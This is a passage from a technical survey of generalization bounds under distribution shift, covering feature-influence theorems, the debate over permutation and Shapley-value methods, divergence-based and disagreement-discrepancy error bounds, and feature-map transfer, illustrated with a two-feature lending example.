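| Function | Training error | Influence of feature 1 | Influence of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "feature 1" (the labelling rule) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "feature 2" | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| "feature 1 or feature 2" | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Sen and colleagues turn this observation into two theorems. Their paper writes f for a feature, but f already stands for the labelling rule here, so j replaces it below. Apart from that change, their first definition is

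ιⱼ(h) = E[ ℓ( h(X), h(X₋ⱼUⱼ) ) ].

X is an input from the training distribution, and X₋ⱼ is the same input without feature j. Uⱼ is a value of feature j drawn independently from that feature's own distribution. The loss ℓ is 1 if its two arguments differ and 0 if they match, so its expected value E is the probability that they differ.

Their second definition makes precise the idea that training behaviour leaves influence open. For a number δ between 0 and 1/2, the influence ιⱼ is *(ε, δ)-unconstrained* for a predictor h if there are predictors h₁ and h₂ such that

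P( h(X) ≠ hᵢ(X) ) ≤ ε for i = 1, 2, with ιⱼ(h₁) ≥ δ and ιⱼ(h₂) ≤ 1 − δ.

**Theorem 1.** Suppose some condition φ on inputs satisfies P(φ(X)) ≤ ε and P(φ(X₋ⱼUⱼ) and not φ(X)) = γ. Then for any h, ιⱼ(h) is (ε, γ/2)-unconstrained.

The condition φ picks out inputs that are rare in training but common after the redraw. To prove the theorem, Sen and colleagues replace h's outputs on these inputs with coin tosses and keep its outputs everywhere else. The altered function disagrees with h on at most a fraction ε of training inputs. With probability γ, the redraw moves an ordinary input to one where the output is a coin toss, and the output then changes half the time. The average influence over all such altered functions is at least γ/2, so at least one has an influence that high. A matching argument gives the upper limit.

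Suppose the two features always agree in training, and let φ be "the features disagree". Then ε is 0 and γ is 0.5. By the theorem, some function that matches the labelling rule in training gives feature 2 an influence of at least 0.25. The function that returns feature 2 gives it an influence of 0.5. The definition's other half, an upper limit of 1 − δ, adds nothing for yes/no features, because their influence never exceeds 0.5.

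### A bound on the influence gap

The second theorem gives a sufficient condition for two predictors to have similar influences. It uses a third definition, the expected disagreement between predictors h and h′:

err(h, h′, X) = E[ ℓ( h(X), h′(X) ) ].

**Theorem 2.** If err(h, h′, X) ≤ ε₁ and err(h, h′, X₋ⱼUⱼ) ≤ ε₂, then |ιⱼ(h) − ιⱼ(h′)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂.

To see why, write X′ for the redrawn input X₋ⱼUⱼ and code the outputs as 0 and 1. The influence of feature j on h is then the average of |h(X) − h(X′)|, and likewise for h′. By the triangle inequality, these two averages differ by at most the average of

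|h(X) − h(X′) − h′(X) + h′(X′)|.

Regrouping the terms gives |(h(X) − h′(X)) + (h′(X′) − h(X′))|. A second use of the triangle inequality limits this to

|h(X) − h′(X)| + |h′(X′) − h(X′)|.

The first term averages to the two predictors' disagreement on the training distribution, and the second to their disagreement on the counterfactual distribution. If the predictors agree both before and after the redraw, then either both change their output or neither does.

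The theorem holds for any two functions, so the labelling rule f can take the place of h′. The disagreements then become errors:

|ιⱼ(h) − ιⱼ(f)| ≤ e(h) + e′(h).

In the example, each feature's influence on the model differs from its influence on the labelling rule by 0.25. The training error is 0.05 and the counterfactual error is 0.25, so the bound is their sum, 0.30. The bound exceeds the actual difference by 0.05 because of trials in which the input is in the last row of the table both before and after the redraw. The model is wrong both times in such a trial, but neither its output nor the correct label changes. These trials have a probability of 0.025 and the bound counts them twice, which accounts for the whole gap.

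### From counterfactual error to mutual information

Sen and colleagues stop at their second theorem, which requires the counterfactual error. A developer without labels for redrawn inputs can replace that error with any of the upper limits from the previous section. Total variation gives

|ιⱼ(h) − ιⱼ(f)| ≤ 2e(h) + TV.

For a counterfactual distribution, the distance depends only on how strongly feature j is tied to the other features. *Mutual information*, which here equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures such ties:

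I = Σ p(x)·ln( p(x) / (p(xⱼ)·p(x₋ⱼ)) ).

The product p(xⱼ)·p(x₋ⱼ) is the probability of x under the counterfactual distribution. Pinsker's inequality then gives

|ιⱼ(h) − ιⱼ(f)| ≤ 2e(h) + √(I/2).

Mutual information measures how much knowing the other features reduces uncertainty about feature j. The uncertainty, or *entropy*, of a feature is the average of ln(1/p), where p is the probability of the value it takes. A feature that is "yes" half the time has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats. Feature 2 matches feature 1 with a probability of 90%, so knowing feature 1 reduces the entropy of feature 2 to 0.325 nats. The mutual information is the difference, 0.368 nats.

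If feature j is independent of the others, the mutual information I is zero, the redraw leaves the distribution unchanged, and the gap is at most twice the training error. If the other features determine j completely, I equals the entropy of j. Adding features to the input can raise I but never lower it, because extra information cannot make j harder to predict. A feature in a long input can therefore have high mutual information with the rest even if no single other feature predicts it well.

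In the example, the total variation form gives 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 and the mutual-information form gives 0.53. Both bounds are vacuous, since influences between 0 and 0.5 can't differ by more than 0.5. The maximum density ratio limits the counterfactual error to 0.25, so the bound on the gap is again 0.30, even though this form uses no information about which row the model gets wrong. Chi-squared divergence gives 0.39. All the forms become useful when the correlation is weaker and the model is more accurate. If the features agreed in 70% of cases and the model erred on 1%, the total variation and mutual-information bounds would both be 0.22.

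The total variation form of the bound cannot be improved when the features are perfectly correlated in training. The rules "feature 1" and "feature 2" then never disagree on training inputs, and the total variation distance is 0.5. The influence of each feature differs by 0.5 between the two rules, which is exactly the bound. The mutual-information form gives a looser bound of 0.59.

*On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives a related bound that also uses total variation. It applies to *partial dependence*, a model's average output when one feature has a chosen value and the others vary as in the data. If the data distribution shifts while the model stays the same, the partial dependence changes by at most 2B·TV, where B is the largest absolute output and TV is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions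 of the other features. Redrawing the feature of interest leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, so its partial dependence is the same under the training and counterfactual distributions.

### When the intended influence is zero

When a feature should have no effect, the developer knows that the labelling rule's influence is zero, and the second theorem gives a lower limit on error. Suppose the lender knows that the correct decision ignores age, and measures an influence of 0.25 for age in the model. Then e(h) + e′(h) must be at least 0.25. With a training error of 5%, the counterfactual error is at least 20%, which the lender can establish without labelling any redrawn applicants. The true counterfactual error is 25%.

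A model can have the intended influence for every feature and still give wrong outputs. For example, if the correct output is the value of feature 1, a model that outputs the opposite value has the intended influence for both features but is wrong about everyone.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) study a related ideal in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. A model is *counterfactually invariant* to an attribute if changing the attribute never changes the prediction. Some of their attributes, such as the sentiment of a product review, can only be changed by rewriting the text, which is difficult to automate. They therefore derive consequences of invariance that can be checked on ordinary data. Which consequence applies depends on what causes what in the data. In some cases, the prediction must be statistically independent of the attribute among examples with the same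 label.

Suppose that the two features are independent in the whole population and agree in 90% of training cases only because of how cases entered the sample. That condition applies in this situation. Among training cases labelled "no", the original model outputs "yes" exactly when feature 2 is "yes", so it fails the test. But if the features always agree in training, a model that outputs feature 2 passes, because feature 2 never varies among cases with the same label. Feature 2's influence is still 0.5. Passing the test is therefore not sufficient for invariance, though it is necessary, and Veitch and colleagues regard this gap as a basic limit of data collected without intervention.

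### Impossible inputs

Measuring a feature's influence means running the model on inputs that rarely or never occur in training. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, object to every method that does this. In their example, a model's inputs include gender and pregnancy, and shuffling pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Their 2021 journal version, written with Siyu Zhou, is titled *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*. Borgonovo and colleagues raise the same objection, using the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

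Hooker and Mentch tested permutation importance on simulated data with ten features, where the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The first five features had equal weights, and the first two were correlated at 0.9. Random forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 cases ranked the two correlated features above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a larger weight. When the features were independent, all the rankings were correct.

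Linear models ranked the features correctly whether or not the features were correlated. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, a feature's expected importance depends only on its fitted weight and its spread. Redrawing a feature's values therefore distorts its importance only when the model is flexible and its predictions are arbitrary where it has no data.

A smaller simulation shows how this happens. The outcome depends only on the first of two features, which again have a correlation of 0.9. A random forest is trained on 200 cases. Where there are data, its predictions follow the first feature. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree bases its prediction on cases from one of the two populated corners, depending on its splits. The forest's predictions there vary with both features, so the irrelevant second feature appears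 important.

Hooker and Mentch call such results misleading because the second feature has no effect on the outcome. But the forest's output in those corners does depend on that feature, so the result is correct as a description of the forest. The second theorem bounds this gap between a feature's influence in the model and its influence in the labelling rule. The measurement is unreliable for learning which features affect the outcome, but it is needed to know what the forest will do if the two features are no longer correlated.

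The objection is stronger when an input could never occur. No lender has an intended decision for an applicant who finished school before birth, so the labelling rule has no defined influence to compare with the model's, and the bound is meaningless. Young applicants with high incomes are rare, but the lender will meet some of them, and each has a right decision. A developer therefore has to check whether the redrawn inputs are unusual or impossible before using feature influence.

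### Redrawing within the training data

One proposed remedy is to redraw the feature from its frequencies among cases with the same values for all other features. The new input then has the same distribution as the training data, so the counterfactual error equals the training error, and the second theorem limits the gap in influence to 2e(h).

Borgonovo and colleagues propose a way to generate new points that approximately follow the original distribution when the features are numerical. They convert each feature to a standard bell-curve scale, predict the chosen feature from the others, shuffle the prediction errors between cases and convert back. If the dependence between the features has a form called a Gaussian copula, the new points follow the original distribution exactly.

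The smaller limit has a drawback, as the two-feature example shows. Each cell gives the influence of feature 1, then that of feature 2.

| Function | Free redraw | Conditional redraw, features agree in 90% of cases | Conditional redraw, features always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "feature 1" (the labelling rule) | 0.50, 0 | 0.18, 0 | 0, 0 |
| "feature 2" | 0, 0.50 | 0, 0.18 | 0, 0 |
| "feature 1 or feature 2" | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.09, 0.09 | 0, 0 |

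At 90% agreement, the conditional gap is 0.09, just under the limit of 0.10. When the features always agree, each determines the other, so a conditional redraw always returns the same value. Every influence is then zero, even that of feature 1 on a function equal to feature 1. The limit of 2e(h) holds in this case because the influences are identical for all functions.

Borgonovo and colleagues describe conditional importance as covering only the information that a feature has and the others lack. They note that if the feature is instead redrawn independently of the others, the corresponding index is zero only if the model ignores the feature, at least for the combinations of the other features that occur. Hooker and Mentch also recommend removing a feature and retraining the model. Like conditional importance, this can miss a feature that the original model uses, because when two features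 carry the same information, the new model can use the remaining one and lose no accuracy.

### The dispute over Shapley values

Redrawing one feature at a time can miss a model's reliance on a group of features. Suppose three features always agree in training and the model outputs the majority value. Redrawing any one of them leaves the other two in agreement, so the output never changes and all three influences are zero. Datta and colleagues therefore also redraw sets of features. They combine the results with the *Shapley value*, a game-theory formula for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Each member's share is the average change in the team's earnings when that member joins, taken over every possible order of joining.

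Calculating Shapley values for a single prediction requires estimating what the model would output if only some of the features were known. Sampled values must replace the unknown features, and researchers disagree over whether to draw these values independently of the known features or conditionally on them.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for free draws. Their simplest example is a model that outputs feature 1, where features 1 and 2 always agree and are coded as 0 and 1. With conditional draws, learning feature 2 first reveals feature 1 and moves the expected output from 1/2 to its final value, while learning it second changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives feature 2 a credit of plus or minus 1/4, the same as feature 1, although the model never uses feature 2. With free draws, feature 2 gets zero credit.

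They answer the objection about impossible inputs by separating a person's real attributes from the values entered into the program. A person's age and income may have common causes, but the entered values are the only causes of the program's output, and anyone can enter any combination. So calculating the effect of an entry requires no theory of how the real attributes affect one another.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue instead that a model's behaviour on spliced inputs is uncontrolled, so explanations based on it are unreliable. They trained a neural network on census data to predict income, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The original and retrained networks gave the same predictions on 98.5% of the data. With free draws, the Shapley value for sex fell to zero after retraining, while conditional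 draws gave similar values for both networks. They conclude that free draws can hide a bias, since the two networks treat nearly everyone in the data alike.

Datta and colleagues found a similar result when they removed gender from their classifiers, but the two groups interpret it differently. Datta and colleagues consider zero influence correct for a feature the model does not use, and would measure bias through other features with a different quantity of interest, such as the difference in approval rates. Frye and colleagues want the explanation to reflect the information a feature carries, whichever input the model gets it from.

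Another of their experiments uses a detector of unusual cases. Each case has 20 features, which in normal cases are noisy readings of one hidden value. In the unusual 1% of cases, the first five features take the opposite value. The detector was perfectly accurate, so a correct explanation of an unusual case should give those five features the most credit. With free draws, the explanation was wrong in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two thirds at the highest. With conditional draws, it was wrong far less often.

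Splicing normal cases together breaks the correlations whose absence marks a case as unusual, so the detector is arguably right to flag the result. Frye and colleagues attribute the failures to the model's uncontrolled behaviour away from the data, but the experiment is better evidence that free draws can be a poor baseline for explaining a single output.

With conditional draws, two models that give the same outputs on the data always receive the same explanation. Frye and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it is a serious limitation for a developer worried about shift. When the two features always agree in training, a model that outputs feature 1 and a model that outputs feature 2 receive identical explanations, even though they disagree on half of all inputs under the counterfactual distribution.

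Causal Shapley values, as defined in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), measure the effect of actively setting a feature, including indirect effects through other features. They can assign influence to a feature that the model never reads directly, but calculating them requires knowing how the real attributes affect one another.

The dispute was still open in 2026. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional form standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) observes that recent releases of widely used software default to free draws. Part of the confusion comes from the 2017 paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee that popularized the method. According to Janzing and colleagues, the paper defined the values with conditional draws but approximated them with free ones.

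In some recent work, the choice between free and conditional draws depends on the question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends free draws for debugging a model and conditional draws for measuring what a feature predicts in the observed data, and notes that the two agree only when the features are independent. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* likewise defends the conditional form for questions about which features carry information, where testing the model far from its data is a real drawback. By this standard, free draws are suited to studying what a model will do when its features no longer depend on each other as they did in training.

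Drawing each missing feature independently may make explanations easier to understand. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that does this, even though it produces more impossible combinations than drawing the missing features together.

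## Divergences that count only what the model class can detect

Total variation distance can be large even when every model in the class has nearly the same error rate on both distributions, because it also counts events that no model in the class could have as its set of mistakes.

Suppose a lender approves everyone above a certain age, and a model only has to learn the age limit. Applicants' ages are spread evenly over a range of 20,000 days, except that every training applicant's age is an even number of days and every later applicant's is odd. The event "odd age" has probability 0 in training and 1 afterwards, so the total variation distance is 1 and the bound based on it is vacuous. But a model with the wrong limit errs only on ages between that limit and the correct one. The numbers of odd and even ages in any such interval differ by at most one, out of 10,000 of each in the full range,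 so the model's error rate on later applicants can exceed its training error by at most 0.01 percentage points.

### The divergence of Ben-David and colleagues

Ben-David and colleagues (2010) compare the two distributions only on events where two functions in the hypothesis class H disagree. Write e(g₁, g₂) for the probability that g₁ and g₂ give different outputs on a training input, and e′(g₁, g₂) for the same probability under the shifted distribution. Their divergence, usually called the HΔH-divergence, is

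d = 2·max |e′(g₁, g₂) − e(g₁, g₂)|, over all pairs of functions in H.

In the age example, H contains one function for each possible limit. Two such functions disagree on an interval of ages, and half of d is 0.0001.

The bound also needs the *joint error* λ, the smallest sum of training and shifted error that any single function in H achieves. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, restate the theorem as follows. For every h in H,

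e′(h) ≤ e(h) + ½d + λ.

The proof relies on a triangle inequality for disagreement: if two functions give different outputs, any third function must differ from at least one of them. Let g be the function that achieves λ. Then

e′(h) ≤ e′(h, g) + e′(g) ≤ e(h, g) + ½d + e′(g) ≤ e(h) + e(g) + ½d + e′(g).

The first and last steps use the triangle inequality, and the middle step uses the definition of d. The sum e(g) + e′(g) is λ.

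The middle step compares only h and g, so the proof works even if the labelling rule changes between the two distributions. Any such change affects λ but not d.

The bound depends heavily on the choice of model class. The table gives the bound for the model "feature 1 or feature 2", which has an error of 0.05 in training and 0.25 on the counterfactual distribution.

| Functions in the class | Half the divergence | Joint error | Bound |
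|---|---|---|---|
| all 16 functions of two features | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| "feature 1 or feature 2" and "feature 1" | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "feature 1 or feature 2" and "feature 2" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| "feature 1 or feature 2" only | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

With all 16 functions, every event is the set of inputs on which some two functions disagree, so half the divergence equals the total variation distance and the bound is no better than before. A smaller class lowers the divergence, but the joint error rises if the class no longer contains a function that is accurate on both distributions.

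### Why the joint error needs shifted labels

Unlabelled inputs from the two distributions are enough to estimate d, because d depends only on where functions disagree with each other. Estimating the joint error requires labels for shifted inputs, because it includes e′(g), the probability that g's output differs from the correct label on a shifted input.

The joint error λ cannot be determined from labelled training examples and unlabelled counterfactual inputs alone. Suppose the two features always agree in training, and the class contains only "feature 2", "always yes" and "always no". If the correct label is feature 2, λ is 0. If the correct label is feature 1, λ is 0.50, because "feature 2" is perfect in training but wrong on half of the counterfactual inputs. The training examples and the unlabelled counterfactual inputs are identical in the two cases. Training labels alone give a lower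 limit on λ (the smallest training error in the class), but an upper bound on the shifted error needs an upper limit on λ.

In practice, people assume that λ is small. Sicilia and colleagues describe this as assuming that some function in the class does well on both distributions, and they warn against forgetting the term. In the table's example, a developer who dropped λ for the class containing "feature 1 or feature 2" and "feature 2" would conclude that "feature 2" errs on at most 0.10 + 0.20 = 30% of counterfactual inputs, when it actually errs on 50%.

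The assumption is riskier when the model learns its own features. Ganin and Lempitsky (2015) used this bound to design a training method, the *domain-adversarial* neural network. One part of the network converts inputs into features, and a second part predicts the label from them. A third part, the discriminator, uses the features to classify each input as coming from the training or the shifted distribution. Training favours features that allow accurate label predictions but make the two distributions hard for the discriminator to distinguish. This reduces the training error and, roughly, the divergence between the converted distributions, but it does not control λ.

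A network that keeps only feature 2 makes the two distributions in the example identical, because feature 2 is "yes" half the time in both. Its training error is 10% and the divergence is zero, but its shifted error is 50%. The joint error rises from 0 for the class of all 16 functions to 0.60. If the features always agreed in training, keeping only feature 1 or only feature 2 would give zero training error and zero divergence, so the method would not favour the right one.

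Sicilia and colleagues cite two general results of this kind. Johansson and others found that converting inputs to features raises the joint error whenever the conversion is not invertible. Han Zhao and others proved that if the label proportions differ more between the two distributions than the features do, lowering both the training error and the divergence raises the error on the shifted inputs. How much either effect matters in practice is unclear, and Sicilia and colleagues assume that the joint error stays small.

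### Disagreement discrepancy

The theorem covers every model in the class at once, whereas a developer usually wants a bound for one trained model. It also requires a search over all pairs of functions, which is often intractable for neural networks. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, keep the model h fixed and search for a single opponent, the *critic*. They define the disagreement discrepancy between h and a function g as

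Δ(h, g) = e′(h, g) − e(h, g).

If g is the labelling rule f, this is exactly the rise in the model's error, so e′(h) = e(h) + Δ(h, f). Nobody can compute Δ(h, f) without shifted labels. But a developer can train a critic to give the same outputs as h on training inputs and different outputs on shifted inputs, which makes Δ(h, g) as large as possible. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the labelling rule's, then

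e′(h) ≤ e(h) + Δ(h, g).

The assumption Δ(h, f) ≤ Δ(h, g) replaces the joint error. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that it is reasonable because nobody chose the labelling rule to make this particular model fail, while the critic is trained to find a rule under which the model does fail.

Holding the model fixed can tighten the bound considerably. One example is a class that consists of "feature 1 or feature 2" and every function that uses at most one feature. "Feature 1" and "feature 2" disagree on both mismatched rows, so half the divergence is 0.40 and the older bound is 0.45. The largest discrepancy between any critic in the class and the model is 0.20, which gives a bound of 0.25, equal to the true error.

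Rosenfeld and Garg give a similar example using points on a plane. If a straight line separates all the training points from all the shifted ones, the older divergence can take its largest value, which makes the bound vacuous. But a straight-line critic that agrees with the model on the training points may be able to contradict it on only about half of the shifted points, in which case the new bound is about 50%. If a simple critic can contradict the model on every shifted point, the new bound is 100%. They consider this correct, since a simple labelling rule could also contradict the model on all of those points.

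All of the improvement comes from restricting the critic. If the critic could be any of the 16 functions, the best choice against "feature 1 or feature 2" would be "feature 1 and feature 2". Its discrepancy is 0.40, the total variation distance, so the bound would return to 0.45. But restricting the critic too much makes the assumption false. Suppose the model outputs feature 2 and the critic can use only feature 2. Every allowed critic then has a discrepancy of zero, so the supposed bound is 10%, but the model errs on 50% of counterfactual inputs.

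Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics, which take as input either the features in the network's last hidden layer or its *logits*, the final scores for each class. With n labelled training examples and m unlabelled shifted inputs, all held out from training, their full bound is

e′(h) ≤ ê(h) + Δ̂(h, g) + √( (n + 4m)·ln(1/δ) / 2nm ),

where the hats mark values measured on the samples. Given the assumption, this holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. It is 3.4 percentage points for 10,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.01. Some of the shifts they tested came with only 68 images, and for these the term is at least 18 points however much training data there is.

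### Results on image data

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, covering everyday objects, satellite pictures and tumour detection. The shifts included new hospitals, later years, drawings in place of photographs, and added blur or frost. They trained networks with five methods, two of them domain-adversarial, and compared the bound with methods that estimate the error without a guarantee. One of these, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of examples from the training distribution above it equals the share the network classifies correctly. It then estimates the error on shifted inputs as the share that fall below the threshold.

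In the table, "held" is the share of cases in which the true error did not exceed the predicted error. "Gap" is the average absolute difference between the true and predicted errors, in percentage points.

| Method | Held, ordinary networks | Gap | Held, domain-adversarial networks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Critic on logits | 98.9% | 15.0 | 75.0% | 9.4 |
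| Critic on logits, no sample-size term | 75.6% | 8.3 | 41.7% | 6.4 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 30.0% | 6.7 | 18.3% | 8.4 |

For ordinary networks, the logit critic gave a bound that almost always held and was about 15 points too high on average. The bound was still informative, even for some shifts that lowered the network's accuracy by 70 points. The estimation methods were closer on average but usually too optimistic, especially on the largest shifts.

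A developer could make an estimation method more cautious by adding a fixed margin to its error estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this, fitting the margin on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out. With a target of 95%, the bound from average thresholded confidence held in 94.4% of cases, with about the same gap as the critic. When it failed, however, it understated the error by almost 9 points on average, compared with 0.1 for the critic.

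The failures with domain-adversarial networks were predictable. Guessing "shifted" whenever a critic and the model disagree turns the critic into a discriminator. If half the inputs come from each distribution, this guess is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2. Domain-adversarial training removes the features that make such guesses accurate, so it also lowers the largest discrepancy a critic can reach, whether or not the model has become more accurate. The network that keeps only feature 2 is an extreme case.

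Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, their assumption is equivalent to the bound. The proof therefore gives little independent reason to believe the bound, and most of the support comes from the experiments. Unlike a purely empirical estimate, the assumption provides a way to anticipate failures, as with the domain-adversarial networks.

### Whether training finds the best critic

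The bound also depends on finding a good critic. The number of disagreements changes in jumps, so gradient-based training cannot maximize it directly and instead minimizes a smooth substitute, called a *surrogate loss*. If the surrogate leads to a weak critic, the bound is too low, and the developer gets no warning of this.

A surrogate is *Bayes consistent* if minimizing it, with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic, also maximizes the true discrepancy. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that two of the usual surrogates, Rosenfeld and Garg's and one that Ginsberg and others published in 2023, lack this property when there are more than two classes.

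With more than two classes, the surrogate losses can make the critic disagree on too few inputs. Disagreeing on an input x adds its shifted probability to the discrepancy and subtracts its training probability, so the best critic disagrees wherever the density ratio r(x) is above 1. With K classes, a critic that perfectly minimizes Rosenfeld and Garg's surrogate disagrees only where r(x) is above 2(K − 1)/K, which is 1.8 for ten classes. For the surrogate of Ginsberg and others, the threshold is K − 1, which is 9 for ten classes. With two classes, both thresholds equal 1, so they match the best critic's.

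Marchant and colleagues propose a different loss for shifted inputs, −ln(1 − q), where q is the probability that the critic gives to the model's output. The loss for training inputs remains −ln q. Their proof that this pair is consistent for any number of classes has a gap. With three classes and an input whose density ratio is 1.5, the combined loss is smallest when q is 0.4, regardless of how the critic divides the other 0.6. If the critic gives 0.3 to each of the other classes, its top choice is still the model's output, so it agrees with the model where it should disagree. The proof assumes that the model's output is the critic's top choice only if q is above 1/2, which is true for two classes but not always for three. Counting any q below 1/2 as disagreement would close the gap.

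The formula is a rearrangement of a loss that Pagliardini and others published in 2023. Rosenfeld and Garg had already compared that loss with their own. They objected that it can be small while the critic still agrees with the model, and they found slightly larger discrepancies on average with their own loss. Marchant and colleagues reran the experiments on the same 11 datasets and got the opposite result. The −ln(1 − q) loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model.

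A stronger critic makes violations rarer but does not eliminate them. Among the domain-adversarial networks, the bound failed 13 times with the older surrogate and 6 times with the replacement. For small values of δ, the bound failed more often than δ allows with both surrogates, whereas Rosenfeld and Garg reported failure rates at or below δ for ordinary networks. The sampling term accounts for failures at rate δ, so the excess suggests that the assumption was false in some cases.

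Marchant and colleagues also altered shifted images slightly, choosing changes that would raise the true error without raising the bound. The more images they altered, the more the bound understated the error. On one dataset of everyday objects, the bound from the replacement loss was too low even before any alteration, at 44.2% against a true error of 46.5%. With half the images altered, the bound was 47.0% and the error 69.7%. These figures come from single runs and may not be reliable for comparing the surrogates on individual pairs of distributions.

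The stronger critic also makes some bounds useless. In the same experiments, the replacement loss gave a bound of 100% for every shift on three datasets whose unaltered images had true errors between 25% and 62%. The older surrogate gave bounds between 84% and 100% for those shifts, so it was not much more informative.

### Changed labels and inputs that never overlap

The joint error can be large because the class has no good function or because the labels change between the distributions. Han Zhao and others (2019) proved a bound that isolates the change in labels. It replaces the joint error with the average difference between the training and shifted labelling rules, taken over the training inputs or the shifted inputs, whichever average is smaller.

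Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, object that this average may have no definite value. The training distribution does not determine labels for shifted inputs that never occur in training, such as the photographs with a yellow corner pixel in the cats and dogs example. Averaging over the training inputs instead has the same problem if some of them never occur after the shift.

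Their solution is to compare the labels of different but nearby inputs. As with the Wasserstein distance, they pair training inputs with shifted ones so that the average distance within a pair is small. A small penalty on the pairing ensures that there is only one best solution. Let S be the resulting distance between the inputs, including the penalty, and let C be the average distance between the labels within each pair. The bound is

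shifted loss ≤ training loss + L_h·L′·S + L·C.

Here L_h limits how fast the model's output changes with the input, L′ limits how fast the loss changes with the output, and L limits how fast the loss changes with the label. The proof is the same as for the Wasserstein bound, except that the labels within a pair can also differ, which adds at most L times the distance between them to the difference in loss. The bound also covers regression and labels that are partly random.

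C can also be positive when the labelling rule stays the same, as it does in the two-feature example. Turning the training distribution into the counterfactual one requires moving 0.40 of the probability from matched rows to mismatched rows. The penalty spreads these moves evenly, so half of them change feature 1 and therefore the label. As the penalty shrinks, C approaches 0.20 and the bound approaches 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.65, compared with 0.45 from total variation.

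Chen and Xia tested the bound on a network that predicts how stable enzymes with small mutations are. They trained it on the largest of 180 enzyme families and estimated the bound for each of the other 179. The network's errors were generally just below the bounds. But estimating C takes labelled examples from the shifted distribution, and anyone who has those can measure the model's error directly. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining an error than for predicting one, since it separates the part due to unfamiliar inputs from the part due to different labels.

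S is also hard to estimate when the inputs have many features, because two samples from the same distribution can then lie far apart. Chen and Xia correct for this by splitting each sample in half and using the distance between the halves to remove the part of the estimate due to sampling.

### Transfer between distributions with no inputs in common

Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, question whether bounds should start from the distance between distributions. Many large models work well on data quite unlike their training data, but bounds based on a divergence or a density ratio rarely guarantee high accuracy there. Such bounds have to allow for the worst labelling rule that fits the training data, even if the training and shifted tasks are closely related.

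Their alternative is to assume that the two distributions look alike through some *feature map*, a function that keeps certain information about an input and discards the rest. The developer has a set of candidate maps, and at least one must meet three conditions:

- The map keeps everything needed to predict the training labels as well as possible, and inputs with different labels stay separated by a gap.
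- The map places every shifted input near some training input, at less than half the width of that gap.
- Training and shifted inputs that land this close together have the same best label.

This is called the Statistical IRM Assumption, after *invariant risk minimization*, an earlier approach that looks for features on which one predictor is optimal everywhere. With the right map, a developer can label each shifted input by a vote among its nearest training examples.

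Their illustration uses points on a plane and two candidate maps, one that keeps only the horizontal position and one that keeps only the vertical. The shifted points lie where there are no training points, so density ratios are infinite. In the first of three cases, the horizontal map does not separate the training labels, so the training data alone identify the vertical map as the right one. In the second, both maps separate the training labels, but the horizontal map leaves some shifted points far from any training point, so unlabelled shifted data are enough to rule it out. In the third, both maps pass both tests but predict different labels, so the developer needs labelled shifted points, though only a few.

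The lender's problem can take any of these forms if the lender knows that either income alone or age alone determines the right decision. If the two features agree in 90% of training cases, a rule based on age gets 10% of the training labels wrong, so the lender can rule it out. If they always agree in training, and every new applicant has an income seen in training but an age unlike any seen there, the lender can rule out age using only the unlabelled applications. If they always agree in training, and the new applicants have ages and incomes that were seen in training but not in the same combinations, one correctly labelled applicant with a high income and a low age is enough to show which feature determines the decision. The maximum density ratio is infinite in the last two cases.

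Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that training data alone suffice only if every candidate map that preserves the training labels also relates the two distributions correctly. With unlabelled shifted data, only the maps that also place the shifted inputs near training inputs must meet this condition. Their guarantees apply to large samples, assuming the candidates include a suitable map. That assumption, like the assumption of a small joint error, concerns the shifted labels, so unlabelled data cannot confirm it. If the lender's correct decision depended on both income and age, both maps would be wrong, and the single labelled applicant would only show which wrong rule fit that case.

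## Bounds that depend on the features the model uses

In the cats and dogs example, two rules fit the training photographs perfectly, but one of them reverses its answer when the top-left pixel is yellow instead of red. A bound based only on the distance between the training and shifted distributions is the same for both rules. But only one of the rules depends on the pixel, and Aaronson and colleagues use this difference to derive bounds that hold however much the features a model doesn't use change.

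### Grue and sparse functions

They compare the pixel to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. An object is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and so also fits the definition of "grue". The evidence therefore supports "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally, although the two imply different colours for emeralds in 2030.

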